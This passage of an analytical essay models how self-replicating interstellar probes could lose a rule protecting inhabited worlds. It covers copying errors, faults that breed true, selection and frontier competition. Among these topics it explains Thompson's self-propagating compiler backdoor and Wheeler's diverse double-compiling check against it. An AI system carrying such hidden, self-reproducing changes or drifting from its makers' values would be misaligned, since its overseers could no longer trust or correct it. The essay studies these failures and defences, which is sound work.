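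Cells copy their genes far more accurately than they read them. *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis* gives average error rates of about one in 100 million for copying DNA and one in 10,000 for ribosomes.

Orgel (1970) later published a correction under the same title. Errors need not run away, on the revised view, because they can settle at a level at which the cell still lives and grows. *Clonal Selection in Cultured Human Fibroblasts* describes a case in the bacterium *E. coli*, where an antibiotic raised the error rate and it stabilised at up to 50 times the normal level while the bacteria kept growing. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked*, write Orgel's model as a recursion of this form:

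e(n+1) = a + b e(n).

The error in the tools of a generation-n probe is e(n). Its offspring's tools inherit b times that error, plus a constant error a that building adds even when the parent's tools are perfect. If b is below 1, the error approaches a/(1 − b), the level at which each generation removes as much error as it adds. If b equals 1, the error grows by a every generation, and if b is above 1, it grows faster and faster.

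The mats in the brine retreat further as the water becomes more corrosive, and the reader needs a chemical sensor to detect this. Suppose that building a sensor makes it read 1 per cent too low, on top of any error it inherits. Suppose also that once a sensor reads 50 per cent too low, the reader cannot tell changes in the water from noise, so it no longer connects the mats' movements with any threat and stops classing the mats as patients. If the first probe's sensor is exact, the error develops as follows.

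| b | Error after 10 generations | Error after 50 generations | Error settles at | Error reaches 50% in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | never |
| 0.5 | 2% | 2% | 2% | never |
| 0.9 | 6.5% | 9.9% | 10% | never |
| 0.99 | 9.6% | 39% | 100% | generation 69 |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | no limit | generation 50 |
| 1.1 | 16% | no reading left | no limit | generation 19 |

Keeping b below 1 is not enough to save the mats. At b = 0.99 the error has a limit, but that limit is a reading 100 per cent too low, which is a reading of zero. The limit, a/(1 − b), must stay below the error at which verdicts change, which in this example requires b below 0.98. Building sensors ten times more accurately would lower the limit for b = 0.99 to a harmless 10 per cent, but at b = 1.1 it would only postpone the failure from generation 19 to generation 42.

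Biologists still disagree about whether errors in protein synthesis increase as an organism ages. *Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity* (Ke, Mallik and colleagues, 2017) reports that studies in the 1980s found no clear increase in cultured human cells or in ribosomes from mouse livers, although many of those studies tested ribosomes outside the cell. The review *Proteostasis and ageing dissidence* describes protein synthesis as becoming more error-prone with age. Ke and colleagues measured errors in cells from young adults of 17 rodent species and found that cells from longer-lived species tend to make fewer, so the basic error rate may matter even if it stays constant through life. Zheng and colleagues replaced one yeast gene with a variant from another strain, which cut errors by about 8 per cent and lengthened life by about 9 per cent.

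The survival of cell lineages is better evidence about probes than the ageing of individuals. Bacteria have used ribosomes to build ribosomes for billions of years, so machinery that builds its own replacements can stay accurate indefinitely. But natural selection helps keep bacterial ribosomes accurate, as it helps to preserve HOX genes. *Clonal Selection in Cultured Human Fibroblasts* concludes that clones with few errors divide more vigorously and come to dominate a culture. Selection would not remove probes with a failed chemical sensor unless their factories also needed that sensor.

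### Kowald's forty-five generations

Kowald, who works at an institute for research on ageing, applied the idea to probes. He says that too little is known about self-replicating machines for a realistic model and offers a "toy model" instead. A probe's functional status S falls by a fixed proportion each generation:

S(n) = qⁿ.

As S falls towards a critical level S_d, replication takes longer, and at that level it stops altogether:

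T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d).

Kowald sets q at 0.95, so every generation loses 5 per cent of its parent's function, and S_d at 0.1, so replication collapses when a probe has 10 per cent of its original function. He sets k at 425, which makes the first replication take 500 years. In his model, stars are 5 light years apart, so a flight between them at a hundredth of the speed of light takes another 500 years.

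Function falls below 10 per cent in generation 45, and the expansion never passes 225 light years. It slows long before then, with the probes covering the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000. By Kowald's formula, replication alone takes about 91,000 years in generation 44. Without the losses, the probes would have reached 225 light years in 45,000 years.

The formula leads to collapse for every q below 1, because it includes no repair of inherited faults. If *e* stands for −ln S, Kowald's assumption becomes e(n+1) = 0.051 + e(n), which is Orgel's recursion with b equal to 1. Replication stops when *e* reaches 2.3. If each generation removed 3 per cent of the error it inherited, *e* would level off at 1.7, function would level off at 18 per cent, and the lineage would never collapse. If each generation removed half, function would level off at 90 per cent.

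Longer hops would also preserve more function, because a lineage would need fewer generations to cross the Galaxy. A lineage that crossed in 23 generations would finish with 31 per cent of its function even at Kowald's rate of loss. One that took 10,000 generations would have to lose less than 0.023 per cent in each to finish with 10 per cent.

### Whether makers would pay for accuracy

Kowald concedes that engineers could in principle build a probe that never suffers an error catastrophe, just as cells avoid one, but he argues that nobody would want to pay for it. He expects self-replicating probes to develop gradually from mining robots and machines that make their own spare parts. Once a probe can build telescopes and power stations at another star, its makers need only add the blueprints for another probe. This would give them a cheap survey of nearby stars, but the benefit shrinks with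 distance, because remote systems pose less of a military threat and each new system adds fewer discoveries.

The people who pay for the probes would also want quick results. Even without errors, Kowald's probes would need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away. The longest-lived animals live for roughly 100 to 200 years, and he estimates that members of a species that had abolished ageing would live for about 1,000 years on average before dying of disease or in an accident. Higher accuracy slows replication because the factory rejects more parts and must build more inspection machines, but very low accuracy also slows it because badly made equipment works inefficiently. Kowald concludes that replication is fastest at an intermediate accuracy, which is too low for indefinite reproduction.

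He supports this last step with a sketched, unnumbered curve and does not show how much extra time a lineage would need to stay above the threshold. If removing 3 per cent of inherited error is enough, as it would be in his example, the extra time could be small.

His reasoning also depends on makers caring little about the distant future. Makers who write a patienthood criterion for a ten-thousandth descendant do care, and they could accept slower replication in return for accuracy. They would still have to direct their effort to the sensors that recognise patients. Better furnaces and drills partly make up for the time they take to build, because a probe with poor ones replicates slowly. Better sensors may only add to the building time, so makers who cut back on inspection would have a reason to start with the reader.

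This difference doesn't show up in a single number for function. Suppose that in Kowald's model the reader stops recognising the mats when function falls below 50 per cent. This happens in generation 14, and the next 30 generations keep replicating with a faulty reader. If each generation lies 5 light years further out, about 97 per cent of the space the probes explore lies beyond the last generation with a working reader. Makers who worried mainly about harm to patients might even welcome an early collapse of replication, if it came before the reader failed.

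### Calibration against an outside standard

Ellery answers Kowald with error-correcting codes and with precise measurement and calibration. The codes do not address the errors Kowald describes, which spread "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. For measurement and calibration, Ellery cites *The Perfectionists*, Simon Winchester's popular history of precision engineering, and offers no model or error rates.

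In the recursion, more precise manufacture lowers a. Calibration means adjusting an instrument until it agrees with a reference, and it lowers b only if the reference does not carry the parent's errors. If a parent carefully adjusts every new sensor to match its own, b stays at 1.

Freitas and Merkle report that Pavel Luksha, who studies self-reproduction, distinguishes near replication of a parent from near replication of an ancestor. If inspectors allow each probe to differ from its parent by 1 per cent, the lineage can drift by about 50 per cent in 50 generations and still pass every inspection. Comparing each probe with the first one would keep the difference within 1 per cent, but inspectors would need a way to recover the first probe's standards, because that probe is many light years away.

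A probe can take some standards from nature, such as a unit of length from a spectral line. It can check a thermometer at 0.01 °C, the temperature where ice, liquid water and water vapour exist together. To calibrate a new chemical sensor, it can dissolve a weighed amount of pure acid in a measured amount of water and adjust the sensor to the known result. The parent's sensor then has no influence on the new one, so b is zero and the error stays at 1 per cent for as many generations as the probe can purify the acid and weigh it correctly.

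Engineers can produce some standards without a reference. The nineteenth-century English engineer Joseph Whitworth promoted a way to make flat metal plates by scraping three of them until every pair fits together. Two plates can fit perfectly while one bulges and the other has a matching hollow. With three plates, let the bulges be x, y and z, with hollows negative. A perfect fit for every pair requires x + y = 0, x + z = 0 and y + z = 0, so all three must be zero. The worker also rotates the plates to remove twists. Three rough plates can therefore yield flatter ones than the workshop had before.

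No natural standard like a spectral line determines how far a mat must retreat before its retreat counts as accepting a loss. The makers could instead specify a physical test, such as an artificial mat that creeps away from corrosive water over two months, and require every new probe's reader to detect the retreat. A reader that compares images over only ten days would fail. The test would add little delay to a generation of 1,000 years. But it would reveal only the failures of detection that the makers had thought of, and a reader that passed could still miss an organism that took 30 years to withdraw.

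### The hardest parts to manufacture

Calibration also needs good instruments, and a probe may struggle to make them. Peter Marinko, a metallurgist writing for Centauri Dreams in 2026, doubts that a probe could carry out every step of its own manufacture. He notes that NASA's 1980 study assumed a self-replicating system could make about 90 to 96 per cent of its own components and would receive the rest from Earth. The missing parts are the hardest to make, and include precision bearings as well as the semiconductors and sensors that largely make up a reader. An interstellar probe can't wait for deliveries, and any stock the first probe carried would soon run out as its descendants multiplied.

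Marinko also points out that a furnace needs a heat-resistant lining, which has to be made in another furnace, so this is the same kind of manufacturing loop as Orgel's. If a lining sheds impurities into the material for the next lining, the next furnace may contaminate its products, including the glass and silicon for sensors, more heavily. Separating useful elements from asteroid dust adds another source of variation, because methods on Earth rely on gravity, water and air.

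Marinko's post gives no manufacturing tolerances, so it cannot supply values for a or b, and he accepts that physics does not forbid such probes. If he is right that they cannot complete the chain, no lineage will last long enough for its criterion to matter. It would be more worrying if probes got round the difficulty with cruder substitutes, because a factory can probably do without a good chemical sensor more easily than without a good furnace.

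One remedy would be to make the factory depend on the reader's instruments. If the refinery used the same chemical sensor to control its acid baths, a fault that hid the mats' behaviour might also spoil the metal. The refinery would have to require at least as much accuracy as the reader, over the same range. Otherwise the sensor could become too inaccurate for the reader while remaining good enough for the refinery.

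### Faults that breed true

In Kowald's model, errors add up until replication stops. A fault can also pass unchanged from parent to offspring without harming replication. Freitas and Merkle quote Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, who calls this "physical mutation". His example is a construction error in a robot arm that makes the arms it builds more likely to have the same error, even though the blueprint has not changed.

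Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold in the same way. In his example, which also appears in Freitas and Merkle, a defective lever arm still works, but every lever arm made with its help has the same defect. The machines then inherit information that was never in their stored instructions.

The chemical sensor could acquire a fault of this kind. Suppose the factory adjusts each new sensor until its readings match those of a master sensor, then sends one of the new sensors along as the master for the next factory. One master develops a film over its tip and gives the same reading for all water above a certain acidity. The factory adjusts every new sensor to match it. Above that acidity, the mats still withdraw further as the water becomes more corrosive, but the reader detects no change in the water.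 Because the criterion requires a loss "in proportion to what is at stake", the reader no longer classes the mats as patients.

For this fault, b is 1 and a is zero in the recursion after the first accident, so the error stays constant in all later generations. Watching for a gradual decline or comparing a probe with its parent would therefore not reveal it. Calibration with a range of freshly made acids would detect it at once, provided that the range included strong ones.

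Yudkowsky asks whether anyone has audited a replicator's design to ensure that probable mutations cannot produce another viable design. An audit for physical mutations could start with a list of every tool that shapes or adjusts another tool. A fault could reproduce itself wherever these tools form a closed loop, as when a master sensor adjusts a new sensor that becomes the next master. The designers would then need an independent standard somewhere in the loop.

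### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's check

Software can carry inherited changes of the same kind. A compiler translates human-readable source code into the machine code that a processor runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates and use an old version to compile the new one. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, explained the danger of such inherited changes in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

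His harmless example is the symbol \v, which stands for a control character with the code number 11. When programmers first add this symbol to a compiler, they must write the number 11 in its source. After compiling that version, they can replace the number in the source with \v, and the existing compiler will supply the 11. Every later compiler built this way still translates \v to 11, although the number no longer appears in the source.

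Thompson then described how to hide a back door. A programmer changes the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. A second change makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a compiler. The programmer compiles this version once and then removes both changes from the source. Inspecting the source will now reveal nothing wrong, but the altered compiler will insert both changes into any compiler it builds from that source.

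Suppose the description stores the reader's program as source code, and each parent compiles it for whatever processors it has built. The source requires the reader to compare images over one "year", and the existing compiler supplies the number of days in a year, as with \v. If a fault in one compiler changes that number from 365 to 10, every compiler built with it will also supply 10. The reader will again miss the slow withdrawal of the mats, even though the criterion and the source code will be identical to the first probe's.

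A hash of the source would not detect the change. A hash of the compiled compiler would detect it if all probes used the same compiled file, but a parent with different processors has to produce a new one. If the change was present before launch, an inherited hash would preserve it.

David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a check called diverse double-compiling, which he published in 2005 and set out more fully in 2009. It uses a second compiler of independent origin:

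1. Compile the source of the suspect compiler with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the new result, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

The program from the first step will usually differ from the suspect compiler, because the second compiler generates different machine code. It should still behave as the source specifies, so in the second step it should compile the source into exactly what a sound version of the suspect compiler would have produced. In the example, the second compiler supplies 365 days and the suspect one supplies 10, so the final files differ. The second compiler can have faults, as long as it compiles this source correctly and does not contain the same hidden change.

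The check requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same source. Training a neural network often gives slightly different weights on different hardware, so Wheeler's comparison would not work directly for a reader whose criterion is stored in learned weights. The lineage must also keep its two compilers independent. If a probe ever uses the first to rebuild the second, a hidden change in the first could spread to the second. Two compilers running on faulty processors from the same factory could also make the same mistake.

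A probe could apply a similar check to its instruments by measuring the same water with two chemical sensors that work on different principles, such as an electrode and a dye that changes colour with acidity. A film over the electrode would not affect the dye. But two physical instruments never agree exactly, so the probe must allow some difference and will miss smaller faults. Wheeler's bit-for-bit comparison has no such margin, but it only shows that the compiled program matches its source. If an earlier probe had changed the source to require a ten-day comparison, both compilers would translate the changed instruction correctly, and Wheeler's check would not detect the change.

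## Population models: selection among probes that differ

Faults in copying or manufacture remove the criterion from one probe at a time, but the number of probes without it also depends on how fast the affected probes' descendants multiply. If obeying the criterion reduces the number of offspring a probe produces, probes that have lost it will multiply faster than the rest. The loss can then spread to most of the population, even if the faults that cause it are too rare to worry the makers.

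### How a rare loss becomes common

Suppose a probe without the criterion leaves *k* offspring per generation and a probe with it leaves (1 − *s*)*k*, where *s* is the selection cost. Among the offspring of probes with the criterion, a fraction *u* lack a working one. The loss rate *u* covers every kind of fault, whether in the text, the reader or the tools. If *W*(n) probes have the criterion in generation n and *L*(n) probes lack it, then

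*W*(n+1) = *k*(1 − *s*)(1 − *u*) *W*(n)

*L*(n+1) = *k* *L*(n) + *k*(1 − *s*)*u* *W*(n).

Let *x* be the number of probes without the criterion for each probe with it, *L*/*W*. Dividing the lower equation by the upper one gives

*x*(n+1) = *x*(n) / ((1 − *s*)(1 − *u*)) + *u*/(1 − *u*).

*k* has dropped out, so the ratio does not depend on how fast the whole population grows. The formula assumes that raw material is unlimited, so no probe takes a site from another, and that a lineage never recovers a lost criterion.

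The table starts from a population in which every probe has the criterion and sets *u* at one in a million.

| Selection cost *s* | Without : with, after 23 generations | Without : with, after 10,000 generations | Generations until even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 43,000 | 1 : 100 | 693,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 : 43,000 | 1 : 58 | 46,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 : 43,000 | 22 : 1 | 6,900 |
| 0.01 | 1 : 39,000 | above 10³⁹ : 1 | 920 |
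| 0.1 | 1 : 11,000 | above 10⁴⁵⁰ : 1 | 110 |

If the Galaxy takes 23 generations to fill, selection hardly matters, even when probes that obey the criterion produce a tenth fewer offspring. If it takes 10,000 generations, a reduction of one in a thousand leaves the criterion in fewer than 5 per cent of probes. The ratios in the last two rows exceed any possible number of probes, so in practice no probe with the criterion would remain.

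For small *s*, the two kinds become equally common after roughly ln(1 + *s*/*u*)/*s* generations. Because *u* appears only inside the logarithm, more accurate copying delays this point only a little. With *s* at 0.1, cutting the loss rate *u* from one in a million to one in a billion delays it from generation 110 to generation 176. Cutting *s* to 0.01 instead delays it to generation 920.

The formula gives only averages, so there is an exception when losses are so rare that none may happen. If *u* were 10⁻¹², about the chance of a copying error in the two-sentence criterion at Ellery and Eiben's target rate, the chance of any loss in 10¹¹ copyings would be only about one in ten. Coding could plausibly achieve this rate for the text, but nobody has a comparable figure for the reader, where a fault is more likely.

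The disadvantage *s* can be substantial even for a lineage that never meets a patient. The reader in the earlier example watches a site for a year before the miners start. If the probe can do nothing useful in the meantime, the wait lengthens a 1,000-year generation by 0.1 per cent. In a population that triples every generation, that delay alone gives an *s* of about 0.001. If one attractive moon in a thousand is inhabited and a probe that gives it up loses half its offspring, *s* rises by another 0.0005.

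Selection is slower if parents survive and go on building, as they do in Ellery's calculation, because a rule that reduces births does not remove the probes that already exist. With two offspring per probe per generation and *s* at 0.1, the two types reach equal numbers after about 170 generations instead of 110.

A rival civilisation could also deliberately launch probes without the criterion. If it launched one for every million that carried the criterion, and *s* was 0.001, its probes would equal the others in number after about 13,800 generations, even without any copying errors.

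### Eigen's error threshold

Selection can also preserve information. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out when it does, for the short self-copying molecules that may have preceded life. Suppose that one sequence, the master, leaves *a* copies for every copy that a mutant leaves, and that a fraction *Q* of the master's copies are exact. Ignoring the rare mutants that change back, the master holds its place in the population only if

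*aQ* > 1.

If each of the *N* units in the sequence has a chance *m* of being copied wrongly, *Q* is (1 − *m*)ᴺ, and the condition becomes approximately *N* < ln *a* / *m*. A master with a 5 per cent advantage can persist with errors in up to 4.8 per cent of its copies. For a sequence of 100 units, this allows an error rate of about one in 2,000 per unit. Below this threshold, selection removes mutants as fast as copying creates them and the master can last indefinitely, but at higher error rates mutants accumulate until the master is lost.

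Selection protects the instructions for building a constructor in this way. A probe with a broken constructor cannot reproduce, so if each working probe builds two new ones, working constructors persist as long as more than half of the copies work.

A patienthood criterion gives its carriers no reproductive advantage. They leave 1 − *s* offspring for every one left by a probe without it, so *a* is 1 − *s*. The condition (1 − *s*)*Q* > 1 fails for every *s* above zero, even with perfect copying. If *s* is zero, it still fails at any loss rate above zero, because nothing replaces the carriers lost to errors. The threshold therefore gives the makers no target, since no loss rate is low enough for selection to begin repairing the damage.

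A small advantage would change this. If the criterion raised a probe's number of offspring by 0.1 per cent and *u* was one in a million, the probes without it would level off at about one in a thousand. Making the refinery depend on the reader's chemical sensor is meant to create such an advantage, but it protects only the sensor. A probe could keep the sensor working for its acid baths and ignore what it revealed about the mats.

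### The fear of mutant probes

Sagan and William Newman argued against building such probes in a 1983 reply to Tipler. According to Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, they feared that mutant probes might wipe out their makers' home world, or escape every limit on reproduction and turn all the matter in the Galaxy into more probes. In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, Nicholson and Forgan (2013) summarise the worry in terms closer to a lost criterion, writing that a mutant might no longer share the goals of a healthy probe and might destroy what its makers had sent it to find.

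The part of Sagan and Newman's case about what prudent makers would do is weak. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, objects that civilisations are rarely united, so a few individuals could launch probes in defiance of a ban once the technology is good enough. This objection does not show that the probes are any less dangerous and, if anything, suggests that careless launches are more likely.

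Wiley argues that the risk of a runaway probe is small. Exploring the Galaxy takes about 10¹¹ replications, roughly one per star, while the cells of a human body divide about 10¹⁶ times in a lifetime, and many people never develop a malignant cancer. He concludes that even without engineering to reduce it, the risk for the whole Galaxy should be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer. Nicholson and Forgan think the comparison is wrong because a probe would be more like a body than a cell, with many parts that each correspond to a cell, as well as complicated software.

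People resist cancer because, over hundreds of millions of years, bodies that succumbed to it young left fewer descendants. No such selection among galaxies has prepared probes. Wiley's comparison also concerns runaway growth, whereas a probe that has lost its criterion may outgrow its neighbours by only one part in a thousand. He expects intelligent probes to recognise offspring that are "severely and harmfully abnormal", but offspring that had lost the criterion would be only slightly abnormal by every measure except the criterion itself.

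Many models of exploration omit differences among probes. Nicholson and Forgan simulated probes spreading through 200,000 stars and found that self-replication cut the exploration time for probes using powered flight from about 10 billion years to between 5 and 10 million years. They assumed that every new probe was an exact copy of its parent, so their result does not show whether the probes would still have the same criterion of moral status when they finished.

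### Probes that eat probes

The population models that do include mutants are about predation. In 2005 the astronomers Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some probes might mutate to use others as raw material, since a finished machine is a richer source of parts than an asteroid. If predators kept the number of probes low, this could explain why nobody has seen one.

Forgan tested the idea on a network of 500 simulated stars between about 23,000 and 33,000 light years from the centre of the Galaxy. He connected the stars by the shortest set of links that joins them all. At each star, ordinary probes multiply up to a limit set by local resources, while predators multiply by consuming ordinary probes and die out without them. Both kinds travel along the links. Forgan modelled the two populations with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey such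 as foxes and rabbits, and added migration between stars.

In Forgan's main run, one star begins with 1,800 ordinary probes and 1,000 predators, and every other star is empty. The populations rise and fall with a period of about 9 million years until the swings die away. Without migration, his equations balance at 1,000 ordinary probes and about 430 predators per star. The ordinary probes are then at only 5 per cent of the 20,000 that the star could support, but far from extinction. When he let growth rates or resources differ between stars, the swings continued, and large numbers of ordinary probes still survived. He concluded that predation cannot explain why the Solar System seems empty.

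Predators are present from the start in this model and no ordinary probe ever turns into one, so it cannot show how often mutants would arise. The survival of the ordinary probes also depends on an assumption borrowed from foxes, which starve without rabbits. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, point out that a mutant probe could presumably still mine asteroids. They add this ability, together with a steady rate of mutation. If *H* is the number of original probes and *M* the number of mutants, their equations are

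d*H*/d*t* = α*H* − β*HM* − *BH*

d*M*/d*t* = δ*HM* + (*A* − γ)*M* + *BH*.

Here α is the growth rate of the originals, β the rate at which mutants consume them, δ the gain to the mutants from doing so, *A* the mutants' growth on raw material, γ their death rate and *B* the rate at which originals turn into mutants. Whenever *A* is greater than γ, the originals die out and the mutants fill the Galaxy. This happens even if *B* is zero, as long as there is at least one mutant at the start.

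The result depends on the mutants eating the originals, so it is less alarming than it looks for a rule that the originals carry. In Chen and colleagues' worked example, α is 1, *B* is 0.01, *A* is 0.95 and γ is 0.2. On raw material alone, the mutants grow at a rate of only 0.75, against 0.99 for the originals. If β and δ are set to zero, so that no probe eats another, the originals stay ahead and the mutants level off at about 4 for every 100 originals. A probe that has merely lost a moral rule does not eat the probes that still have it. It can outnumber them only by multiplying faster, and with unlimited resources the number of originals would keep growing even as their share shrank.

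The two cases overlap for some criteria. The two-sentence example counts some probes as moral patients, so a probe that lost this criterion would also lose its reason for leaving those probes' moons alone. Without a separate rule against eating other probes, it could become a predator in these models' sense, and the originals could then disappear much faster than the selection formula predicts.

Chen and colleagues measure success by the number of probes, whatever those probes do. They advise designers to separate the program that recognises other probes as "self" from the one that finds raw material. If a single mutation could damage both, it might produce predators that feed only on the originals, and the population would then swing up and down or settle at a fixed size instead of growing exponentially. With separate programs, a predator could probably still mine, so it would replace the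 originals and the expansion would continue. Makers who cared about the criterion might instead prefer a design in which one mutation could damage both programs. The resulting predators could not outlast the originals they feed on, so some probes with the criterion would survive.

### Where the loss happens

The selection formula assumes that every probe has the same access to empty sites, but in a real expansion only probes near the frontier can reach any. Wiley uses this point to argue against Chyba and Hand. Ordinary probes fly outward at top speed, and predators have to stop and build just as often, so a predator that appears on one side of the expansion can never catch the probes heading the other way. At most, it creates a "predator shadow", a region beyond its birthplace that ordinary probes never reach. Only a ring of separate mutations all around the home star could confine the expansion,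 and he thinks accurate copying makes that many mutations unlikely.

A lost criterion would cast a shadow too, but probes would fill it. Everything beyond the place of the loss might be settled by probes that do not look for patients. How wide that region grows depends on how much faster they travel. Suppose the frontier of probes with the criterion advances at speed *v*, and probes without it can advance at a slightly higher speed *v*′. While the slower frontier moves forward one light year, the faster probes can cover *v*′/*v* light years on a diagonal. By Pythagoras' theorem, they gain

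√((*v*′/*v*)² − 1)

light years sideways on each flank. On a circular frontier that grows from radius *D*₀ to radius *D*, each flank therefore sweeps through an angle, in radians, of this quantity times ln(*D*/*D*₀).

If each hop otherwise takes a little over 1,000 years, skipping the year of watching makes a probe about 0.1 per cent faster. In a model that treats the Galaxy as a flat disc with the home star at its centre, suppose a single loss occurs when the frontier is 1,000 light years out. When the frontier reaches 50,000 light years, that probe's descendants hold about 6 per cent of it. If the loss occurs at 25,000 light years instead, they hold 1 per cent. With a speed advantage of 10 per cent, a loss at 1,000 light years would give them 57 per cent. The region they settle is a wedge, like those formed by microbes spreading across a dish.

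So it matters when a loss happens as well as how often. A loss near home affects far more of the Galaxy than one near the rim. This helps the makers in one respect, because the early copyings are few and are the only ones they could hope to supervise. A loss behind the frontier, where probes already hold the good sites, might never spread.

The inhabitants of a world need only the few probes close enough to reach them to keep the criterion. Wiley's extension of a model by the physicist Geoffrey Landis shows how this local protection could fail. Landis supposed in 1998 that each new colony either founds further colonies or does not, and never changes its disposition. If a third of the colonies found others, and each has about five neighbours within reach, the expansion eventually stops at a shell of colonies that found no others, and the stars beyond it stay untouched. Wiley gave every colony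 a small chance of changing its disposition, 1 per cent per time step in the run he shows. Some colonies in the shell then began founding others, and the expansion went on to reach every star.

A ring of probes that leave an inhabited moon alone is a similar shell, and any loss rate above zero will eventually open it. Suppose five probe sites lie within reach of the moon and each rebuilds its factory every 5,000 years. At a loss rate of one in a million per rebuilding, one of the five loses the criterion about once in a billion years, and at one in a thousand, about once in a million years. The estimate leaves out probes that lost the criterion before arriving from further away.

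### Hanson's frontier

The economist Robin Hanson made the strongest case that competition would strip colonists of every value that put them at a disadvantage. His *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a wave of colonists who send "seeds" from one "oasis", such as a star, to another. Whoever lands first owns the oasis. Colonists can choose how long to stay, how many seeds to build, how tough to make them, and how far and fast to send them.

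His main argument concerns the few colonists at the very front. Suppose that they could regularly increase their numbers while keeping pace with the frontier. Some of them could then give up part of that increase in return for speed, by launching earlier or flying further, and would pull ahead. The old front would no longer be the front. A frontier is stable only when nobody has anything left to trade, so colonists there behave as if they were solving this problem:

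maximise *h*/*T*, subject to *G* ≥ 1,

where *h* is the length of a hop, *T* the time from one landing to the next and *G* the expected number of seeds from one oasis that survive to settle another. At the maximum, *G* equals 1. An oasis may launch a trillion seeds, but on average only one survives.

Colonists in such a race use enormous amounts of resources. If one seed in a trillion survives and the chance of destruction is the same for every light year, a seed twice as tough survives one time in a million, so colonists can justify using up to a million times the resources on each one. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

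Sagan and Newman had used selection to reach the opposite conclusion. In a passage that Hanson quotes, they argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves once they have apocalyptic weapons, so those that last long enough to colonise the Galaxy are the least inclined to conquest. Both arguments could be right about different times. Selection before launch might favour peaceful makers, but it would no longer act on probes that had left and were competing with each other for sites.

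*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) lists three conditions behind the case for a wildfire: enough variety among colonists, enough stability for descendants to resemble their ancestors, and enough generations. Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants. A lineage with excellent error correction might have too little variety, unless rival makers supplied it. Colonists could also prevent a wildfire if they all policed their neighbours and offspring, and Hanson accepts that a standard personality might then control the expansion.

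The number of generations again depends on the length of the hops. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, notes that Hanson assumes short distances between settlements, so selection acts over many generations. Sandberg and a colleague had earlier proposed sending probes directly to distant galaxies, with very few generations. The number of probes that must set out for one to arrive grows exponentially with distance, because each collision with dust can destroy a probe. Sandberg finds that this number stays modest up to some characteristic distance and then becomes prohibitive. Makers could order their probes to make the longest hops they can survive. But if shorter hops make the frontier advance faster, obeying that order would put a probe at a disadvantage, and selection would act against the order as it acts against the criterion.

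### Shulman's reply

In 2012 Carl Shulman answered Hanson with a thought experiment. Two civilisations start to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would expand almost exactly as fast, because they could behave like Locusts and put off using resources for good lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies.

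The Eudaimonians' only handicap while travelling would be the extra instructions in each probe. Shulman estimated that these would enlarge the vast store of technical and astronomical data a probe already needs by perhaps one part in a billion. Since the store is only a small part of the probe's mass, the instructions might slow its travel by one part in a trillion. The Eudaimonians would then fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts over 10 billion light years, far less than the effect of chance differences in the spacing of stars.

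He added that selection has limited time to act. Even a tiny handicap would eventually be decisive in an endless universe, but the expansion of space puts all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach, so the competition ends. Error correction would also keep the probes' instructions from changing. Hanson agreed that the strategy could work but thought it would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

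This is a good reply for values that can wait until the expansion ends. A patienthood criterion takes few resources to carry, in the sense that Shulman describes, because its text is so short. If *s* were only one in a trillion, selection would make no measurable difference over 10,000 generations. But obeying the example rule puts a probe at a disadvantage, because it must leave certain moons alone when it arrives. A probe that waits until the end of the expansion to obey will already have dug up those moons and destroyed mats that it cannot restore.

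The frontier is also where the rule matters most, because the probe that lands first decides what happens to the inhabitants. Hanson's selection acts most strongly on these same probes. At a stable frontier *G* is 1, so a lineage has no spare offspring to give up. If obeying the rule loses it one landing in a thousand, *G* falls to 0.999, and after 6,900 generations only a thousandth of its original number remain at the front. The lineage could avoid this by travelling slightly slower and saving material for more seeds, but then it would fall behind and reach inhabited worlds after other probes had.

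Whether obedience reduces reproduction that much depends on how soon a probe can recognise a patient. Hanson's seeds fly much further than the distance between neighbouring oases, so each has many targets to choose from. If inhabited worlds are rare and telescopes can identify them before launch, an obedient parent can aim elsewhere and lose almost no descendants. But telescopes would not detect organisms under ice from light years away. Hanson also assumes that a seed commits to one oasis and is too weak to try another if the first fails. A seed that finds the mats only after landing must then either break the rule or leave no descendants. In that case, *s* is the fraction of chosen sites with hidden inhabitants.

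How much a rule protecting some worlds would hinder colonists also depends on which worlds it protects. When Hanson allows oases to differ, colonists at the front seek the type that supports the fastest growth, and those behind them try more and more types as the good sites fill up. A rule that protected only poor sites would hinder later arrivals but not colonists at the front, who don't want those sites. If life tends to occur on the bodies richest in water and useful chemicals, the rule would often keep colonists at the front from the sites they want.

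Shulman's point about limited time does hold for a rule that applies during the expansion. With *u* at one in a million and 23 generations, the selection formula implies that most probes keep the criterion unless obeying it reduces their offspring by at least about 45 per cent. With 10,000 generations, the reduction has to stay below about 0.065 per cent, or one offspring in 1,500. A rule against using inhabited worlds could meet this stricter limit if such worlds were rare and easy to see from a distance, but a rule that required a year of watching at every site probably could not.

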